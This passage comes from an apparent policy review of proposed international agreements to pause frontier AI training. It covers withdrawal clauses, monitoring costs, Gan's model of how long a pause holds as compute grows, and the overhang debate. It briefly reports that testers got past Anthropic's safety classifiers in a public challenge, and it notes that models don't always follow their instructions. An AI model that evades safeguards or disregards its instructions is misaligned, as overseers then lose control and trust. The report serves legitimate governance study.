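Preparedness is the only option rated high for accuracy. It covers research on making AI safe as well as society's ability to cope with cyberattacks or sudden unemployment. Governments could ask a council of experts whether the risk had fallen far enough, but they might weigh the dangers differently from the council and resent being bound by its answer. Or they could set narrower technical goals, such as a mathematical proof that a system meets its safety requirements, or a complete account of the concepts a model uses to produce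 its answers. Finke doesn't recommend any particular option and says that none would be enough alone.

Anthropic's 2025 tests of its classifiers show that meeting a precise goal can give false assurance. Testers spent about 3,000 hours looking for a way to bypass the classifiers on every forbidden question, and failed. In a later public challenge, several people got through all the questions within five days. If a treaty had made passing the first test the condition for relaxing a limit on AI, governments would have relaxed it too early.

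### Five years, then a decision

Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limit. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

Finke takes the idea from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members first committed to research and then agreed to binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI develops faster, he would impose the limits at once and leave only the conditions for later. This is sensible, since governments would know more after five years. But he is therefore recommending the one option he could not grade for accuracy, the test he cares about most.

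Another weakness of the plan is that a deadlock could end the pause. If an extension needs everyone's consent, a government that wants to resume can reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the agreement to end. Its companies could spend the fifth year getting ready, a danger Finke himself sees in fixed time limits. Under the MIRI draft, a deadlock would prolong the pause, because the agreement continues indefinitely and any amendment needs consensus in the Executive Council. Either China or the United States could therefore keep the whole world paused.

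Finke suggests that a chosen group of signatories could approve the next phase without the rest. That would stop one reluctant country from bringing the agreement down. But the United States and China, the two countries most likely to disagree, would both insist on belonging to the group.

### Leaving early

Most of the treaties that Finke surveyed let a country withdraw after giving notice:

| Treaty | Duration | Notice | Countries that have used it |
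|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | To the end of 1936, then until someone gives notice | Two years | Japan |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, later extended indefinitely | Three months | North Korea (disputed) |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months | None |
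| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | No end date | One year, after the first four years | None |
| START, 1991 | 15 years | Six months | None |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | No end date | One year, after the first three years | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | One year, longer during a war | None |

Two of Finke's entries need correcting. He gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty's notice period as six months, but the treaty requires three. He also writes that Japan gave notice under the 1922 naval treaty "at the end of the 24-year period", although he gives the treaty's minimum term as around 14 years. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended two years later.

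The naval treaty let members withdraw without explanation, and Japan did so at the first opportunity. He cites the treaty's relative success as a reason to leave out a withdrawal clause if no outside country could develop frontier AI, but its record supports a minimum term more than it supports having no exit.

The Non-Proliferation and ABM treaties allow a country to leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, a day before it would have taken effect. The notice period left time for the talks that eventually produced the 1994 freeze. In January 2003 North Korea declared that it was leaving at once, arguing that only one day of its old notice remained. Many countries have never accepted this, and the United States still considers North Korea in violation of the treaty. An AI agreement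 could close that loophole by making every new notice run from the beginning, but better wording would not have stopped North Korea from restarting its reactor.

The United States followed the rules when it left the ABM Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles. It gave notice in December 2001 and left six months later. President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered defence against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks", so his reason concerned third parties rather than a Russian breach. The treaty had only two members, so it ended when one left. An AI agreement that depends on the United States and China could end the same way, even if neither had cheated.

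Finke sets his own notice period at four months, based on a similar case in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The signatories need to be free of the limit before that country catches up. He assumes that the limit is roughly what a single American data centre contributes to a frontier training run today. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt data centre is 12 months, but developers have completed one frontier facility in about four, so he uses the shorter time. In a study of 86 international agreements, about 28 per cent of the notice periods were four months or less.

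The calculation leaves out the time signatories would need to notice the construction and decide how to respond. If that took two months, the outsider would have a two-month head start, although it would still have to train its model. A lower limit makes the problem worse, because a smaller data centre takes less time to build. By Finke's reasoning, a limit as low as the MIRI draft's would require even shorter notice.

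A short notice period also helps the country that leaves at the expense of those that stay. If the United States gave notice, China would have four months to respond before American companies could lawfully exceed the limit. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025 but didn't report it to the Security Council until September 2026, about 15 months later.

The withdrawal clause in the MIRI draft protects the countries that stay. A departing country would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or permanently disable them. After that, the remaining countries could still sabotage or bomb its AI facilities if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that they did not readily find terms that went this far in earlier treaties. The clause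 would do badly on Finke's sovereignty test because a government would keep the right to leave but lose the capability it wanted to regain by leaving.

It may not work either, since a country that has decided to leave might keep its chips. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, or moving important data centres to third countries that could seize them. These work like Schelling's hostages, because the owner can use the chips as long as it keeps its promise.

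### Would anyone believe one government?

A government could also pause alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. A shorter pause might not convince China, because the United States would still be ahead, while a longer one would be convincing but the United States could lose its lead.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a related promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. The paper deliberately excludes promises not to build such AI, so its findings apply to a pause only by analogy. Patell and Guest worry that a rival might attack first if it expected the United States to gain an overwhelming advantage.

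They doubt that money spent up front would reassure anyone. An aggressive government gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack, so it would spend the same amount and wait. A penalty for breaking the promise works better, but only if it is at least as large as the gain from domination. This is the same condition as in the worked example, with domination in place of an early restart. With a penalty that large, neither kind of government would break the promise, so the rival does not need to know which kind it faces.

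Such a penalty is difficult to arrange. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country that dominated the world might not care what other governments thought. A financial penalty that looks huge today could look trivial after years of AI-driven growth. The government's intentions might also change, either because new people took office or because power changed those already in office.

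Patell and Guest suggest several measures that the United States could combine. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that describe how its AI models should behave, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and give Congress more control over first strikes and secret weapons programmes. But models don't always follow their instructions, an official's record may be a poor guide to how they would act in a new situation, and new rules for secret AI weapons could lead rivals to think such weapons are coming.

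One of their more speculative ideas is escrow, in which the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This would make a pause reversible and attach a serious penalty to breaking it, since the chips would keep working until someone resumed forbidden training. But the two sides would have to agree on how many chips were enough, and a country with very powerful AI might be able to take its chips back by force.

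Patell and Guest conclude that a US promise not to use an overwhelming advantage would be hard to believe if rivals were certain that the United States would gain one and want to use it. They are more hopeful about the real situation, in which rivals are unsure of both. Partial reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack, and it would need to last only until the balance of power changed. A promise to pause is easier to verify than the promise they studied, because large training runs need many chips, which are easier to monitor than a government's future use of a model. It is also less tempting to break while nobody yet has the advantage.

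### The steps of September 2026

After the summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. In its statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

Scher and colleagues describe six possible stages on the way to their agreement. Secure communication between American and Chinese officials comes in the second. The two governments would negotiate limits on training in the third and put them into force in the fourth. Trump did not seem to be moving toward such limits. The Associated Press reported on 29 September that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

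That day he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The auditors could become useful if the United States agreed to a pause, because they would already know the companies' systems. But China would be unlikely to rely on them if they answered only to American companies or the American government. The MIRI draft would instead have both countries place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

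## How long can an AI pause hold while computing power grows?

The 2015 agreement capped both Iran's centrifuges and its uranium. Under a cap on uranium alone, a country 12 months from breakout could double its centrifuges every six months without breaking any rule, cutting its breakout time to 6 months after half a year and 3 months after a year. An AI agreement that stops training but lets companies keep installing chips has the same problem, because the forbidden training would take less and less time even if both sides complied fully.

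In the November working paper *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate the date when an AI pause stops being worth keeping.

### Chips, progress and a pause

Computing power grows exponentially in the model:

K(t) = K₀·exp(gt)

K₀ is the computing power installed when the pause starts, t is the time in months, and g is the monthly growth rate. Gan sets g so that K doubles every six months.

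Capability, F, runs from 0, for AI that can automate the engineering behind new models, to 1, for AI that surpasses top human experts. It advances according to

dF/dt = φ(F)·(xK)^ε

The share of computing power that goes into making models more capable is x, so xK is research compute. Gan sets the exponent ε at one half, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of progress. Research productivity, φ(F), rises tenfold between F = 0 and F = 1 because better models help build their successors. Without a pause, the leading country gets from F = 0 to F = 1 in 18 months.

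During a pause, x is zero and F stays constant, but K keeps growing. Anyone who restarts after one year makes progress twice as fast as on the first day of the pause, and anyone who restarts after two years makes progress four times as fast.

### The follower's catch-up time

In Gan's main example, the pause begins at F = 0, with one country six months behind the other. The follower can advance through its own research, which speeds up as K grows, or by learning what the leader already knows, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. It supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first, but this share falls as the gap narrows. With the leader stopped, the follower therefore has to close the last of the gap mostly through its own research, and it needs 12 months to make up the full six-month gap.

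These figures are unmeasured estimates from the AI Futures Project, which in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) put the American lead over China at four to eight months and guessed that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan chose the diffusion rate to fit them.

Suppose the follower secretly resumes while the leader keeps the pause. The leader's response window is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its programme. If both sides have complied until then, the visible gap has not changed since the first day, but the follower can close it faster. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

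### What monitoring has to cost

Gan gives each country a value for four outcomes: 3.2 for a breakout that the other side doesn't answer, 2.5 for a pause that both sides keep, 1.0 for a race, and 0.6 for waiting while the other side breaks out. Both countries prefer the pause to a race, but either would do better still by breaking out unanswered.

Suppose monitoring would turn up evidence of cheating m times a month on average. If the window is w months, inspectors catch a cheater in time with probability 1 − exp(−mw). The other country then restarts and the cheater gets only the 1.0 from racing. Cheating does not pay as long as

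exp(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

which requires m to be at least 0.383/w. The shorter the window, the more monitoring the agreement needs.

The pause can hold only while each country gains at least as much from it as it has to spend on enough monitoring to make cheating unprofitable. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and each gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so neither will accept m above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. With these numbers, the window must be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

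| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so both countries would still choose the pause at month 18 but not at month 24. The pause stops being the better choice at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

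In this model, the monitoring required for deterrence at the start would have only a 32 per cent chance of catching a breakout in time. That is enough to deter a government that weighs average outcomes, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Most governments would presumably want better odds, but even if both countries spent their whole gain from the pause on monitoring, they would have slightly less than an even chance of catching a breakout in time.

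### What moves the limit

If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could hold through month 31.8. Gan's calculation stops there because the example assumes a 36-month pause, which would then end before a cheater could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the window would have to be almost 14 months, so the two countries could not sustain a pause at all.

A slow restart also shortens the time a pause can hold. The limit falls to month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to resume, and to month 10.9 if it needs two. A delay of more than about five months would rule out the agreement from the start. AI companies restarted most of their paused work within weeks in 2026, so engineering may not be the obstacle to a fast restart. Governments may take longer to decide that a breach has happened, as the IAEA's board did with Iran.

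The agreement could also require both countries to do the same safety research. By default, Gan assumes that the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's. In the simulation, making it equally productive cuts the risk of catastrophe from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent for a 36-month pause. Gan applies the same proportional cut in risk to the payoffs above, which raises the value of the pause from 2.5 to 2.6 and moves the limit to month 25.5. The follower could still catch up just as quickly, but both governments would have less reason to cheat and would be willing to pay for more monitoring.

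The limit comes much sooner if the two countries are more alike. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind and relying only on its own research, would catch up in 4.4 months. That is less than 6.89 months, so the pause could not begin unless monitoring became much cheaper. If the countries are also equal in capability, either one is ahead as soon as it cheats, and the limit depends on how large a lead it needs. The pause can hold for 12.4 months if a cheater needs the equivalent of the first 12 months of full-speed progress, but it can't hold at all if six months' worth is enough.

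This could be a problem for Plan A, which would make AI research public. Openness makes cheating easier to detect, but it also helps the follower catch up, and Gan's model does not determine which effect would be larger.

### How far to trust the date

The limit of month 18.9 depends on values that Gan chose for illustration. The four payoffs come partly from values for survival and strategic control that Gan did not base on evidence. Gan also fixes the leader's window for cheating at 12 months, although the leader's computing power is growing too. If that window also shrinks, and the leader needs 12 months' worth of full-speed progress for a decisive advantage, the limit falls to month 12.4. If the leader expects 55 per cent of the control in a race instead of half, the follower gains less from the pause and the limit is month 10.8.

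The model also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. But in the same simulation, a leader that waits all 36 months while the follower cheats still reaches F = 1 first, at month 39.6, because its research is much faster. If finishing first is all that matters, the follower gains little by cheating in this example, and the limit doesn't apply.

The assumed risks matter at least as much. The payoffs are based on a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race and 10 per cent in a pause. The AI Futures Project's worked example assumes a much higher risk from full-speed development, and the simulation that Gan built on it gives 80 per cent for a race and 2.3 per cent for a 36-month pause. With those risks, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than start a race, so its threat to restart is not credible. After 6.1 months of safety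 research, a race is safe enough to make the threat credible, but after 10.4 months the window is too short to deter cheating. It is hard to see how such an agreement would get started if it can deter cheating only from its seventh month to its eleventh. If full-speed development carries a 25 per cent risk instead of 75, pausing is worth less and the limit arrives almost immediately.

The assumed six-month doubling may be too fast. Gan (2026) supports it in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, with data on the compute used to train models, which can grow faster than the stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that OpenAI's stock was growing about 2.2 times a year, or doubling every ten and a half months. Epoch also expected each further tenfold increase to add about a year to the time needed to build the data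 centres. If we put 2.2 into Gan's equation for the follower and keep the 12-month starting point, the limit moves to roughly month 30. If computing power doubled every three months, the limit would be month 10.9.

All of these dates fall well short of the five years that Plan A proposes, though a shorter pause might achieve most of what its supporters want. In Gan's simulation, a race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe. A mutual pause of 12 months lowers the risk to 27 per cent, and one of 24 months lowers it to 7 per cent. These figures assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's AI. If it doesn't, the risk after a 24-month pause is still 79 per cent.

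The direction of the result is more reliable than the date. If chips keep accumulating and nothing else changes, the follower's catch-up time falls towards zero.

### Capping chips as well as training

If governments also stopped the growth of computing power, the window would stay at its original length. A partial cap would make it shrink more slowly, and a stricter cap would slow it further. Plan A would let the production of chips and robots grow fourfold a year, according to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review. The stock would eventually grow at about the same rate, which is the rate Gan already assumes, so Plan A's cap would not extend the 18.9 months. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, give a limit of one doubling a year, though they may mean economic growth. Applied to chips, that limit would allow slightly slower growth than Epoch found at OpenAI.

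A cap on chips should also slow progress outside a pause. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of the software tasks that AI can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the tasks take people. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length. OpenAI's spending forecasts imply slower compute growth, and using them moves the paper's date for AI that can do month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033. But the paper assumes that developers need more computing power for experiments to find better methods. That excludes the main thing Plan A is designed to prevent, a software-driven "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster without many more chips.

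Governments would find a cap hard to negotiate. According to the review of Plan A, there is no obvious way to divide the permits for robots. A limit per person would reduce China's lead, while the United States would object to a limit based on the numbers each country already has. With chips, the United States would probably object to the limit per person, and China to the one based on existing numbers.

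A cap would also mean giving up some of the chips' benefits. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a defence of Plan A by one of its authors, argues that more computing power is good as long as countries cooperate. It proposes to manage the danger through "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side prepares to destroy the other's chips if the agreement collapses. As with any such threat, a government would have to be willing to carry it out on evidence that the rival disputes, and before it is too late.

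Better security would help sooner than slower chip growth would. In Gan's model, halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time at the start of the pause, while halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3 months. The benefit of slower growth builds over the years, so a long pause would need both. Negotiators could also require faster detection as the pause goes on, or schedule an earlier restart.

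### Does a pause store up a sudden jump?

Computing power that accumulates during a pause is also the basis of an older objection to pausing at all. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* illustrates this objection with a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban on AI progress. Chips keep improving during the ban, so when it ends, developers can immediately train much larger models than before. The computing capacity left unused during the ban, called an overhang, could make progress sudden when it would otherwise have been gradual.

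Gan's law of progress gives a rough estimate of the size of the rush. The table shows how long it would take to go from F = 0 to F = 1 after a five-year pause. Without a pause, it would take 18 months. The calculations assume that computing power keeps growing at the same rate after the restart, except in the first row, where growth stops during the pause and then resumes.

| Yearly growth of computing power | Computing power after five years | Speed of research at the same capability | Time for the 18-month stretch |
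|---|---|---|---|
| None during the pause | 1× | 1× | 18 months |
| 2× | 32× | 5.7× | 3.9 months |
| 2.2× | 52× | 7.2× | 3.2 months |
| 4× | 1,024× | 32× | 1 month |

These figures ignore everything else that could delay developers, such as the time needed to run experiments. They also assume that the pause does not change how many chips companies buy, which critics of the argument dispute. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* expects a pause to reduce investment in chips, factories, research and supporting infrastructure, and to discourage people from joining the field. It argues that all of these limit progress, so developers would not have a huge unused capacity to draw on after the pause. A commenter on the post replied that three more generations of Nvidia chips, each four times as good as the last, would let the same money buy 64 times as much computing power. The comment assumes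 that all three generations would arrive during a three-year pause. At Nvidia's usual pace of about two years per generation, the gain would be between 4 and 16 times.

The disagreement depends partly on what the pause covers. If governments stop large training runs but let companies sell access to existing models, the companies still have customers and a reason to buy chips. Plan A goes further and deliberately builds up computing power. The critics' argument is stronger for a pause that also restricts the use of AI, because demand for chips would then fall.

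AI Impacts looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies and found none. This is mildly reassuring, but there can't be many cases in which people stopped using an input while it kept improving exponentially. A second AI Impacts post, *Cruxes for overhang*, discusses whether a developer that resumes will return to its old rate of progress or catch up to where it would have been. In Gan's model, the developer partly catches up, so a 12-month pause at the start delays F = 1 by only about five months.

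In 2026 the debate turned to Plan A. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, compares the plan to stopping a fire outside a city while filling the city with dry wood. He argues that if the agreement collapses, the computing power built up during the pause would make an intelligence explosion much faster, and might even cause one that a chip shortage would otherwise have prevented. The AI Futures Project concedes this risk and gives it as the reason for proposing mutual destruction of chips.

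The review of Plan A questions whether the speed of an intelligence explosion is the main danger. What developers know about alignment when the explosion begins may matter more, and a pause gives them time to learn. People and AI systems would also have some influence over its speed.

Gan's companion paper finds that speed can even reduce the risk. A 12-month pause starting at F = 0 lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, from 75 per cent, even if nobody learns anything about safety during it. This is because the developer has more chips afterwards and spends less time at each dangerous level of capability. A pause that starts after month 12.8 of the 18 raises the risk instead, because the developer spends the pause running a more dangerous model. The result assumes that going twice as fast only doubles the monthly danger of moving to stronger models. If it more than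 doubles the danger, the faster restart could raise the risk, and nobody has data on whether it does.

If unused chips make it dangerous to restart AI development after a pause, that is at least as good a reason to stop adding chips during the pause as it is to keep training. Some people once concluded from the overhang argument that developers should advance as fast as possible, so that the best AI systems would always need most of the world's chips and change would stay gradual. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this suicidal because researchers are too far from solving alignment.
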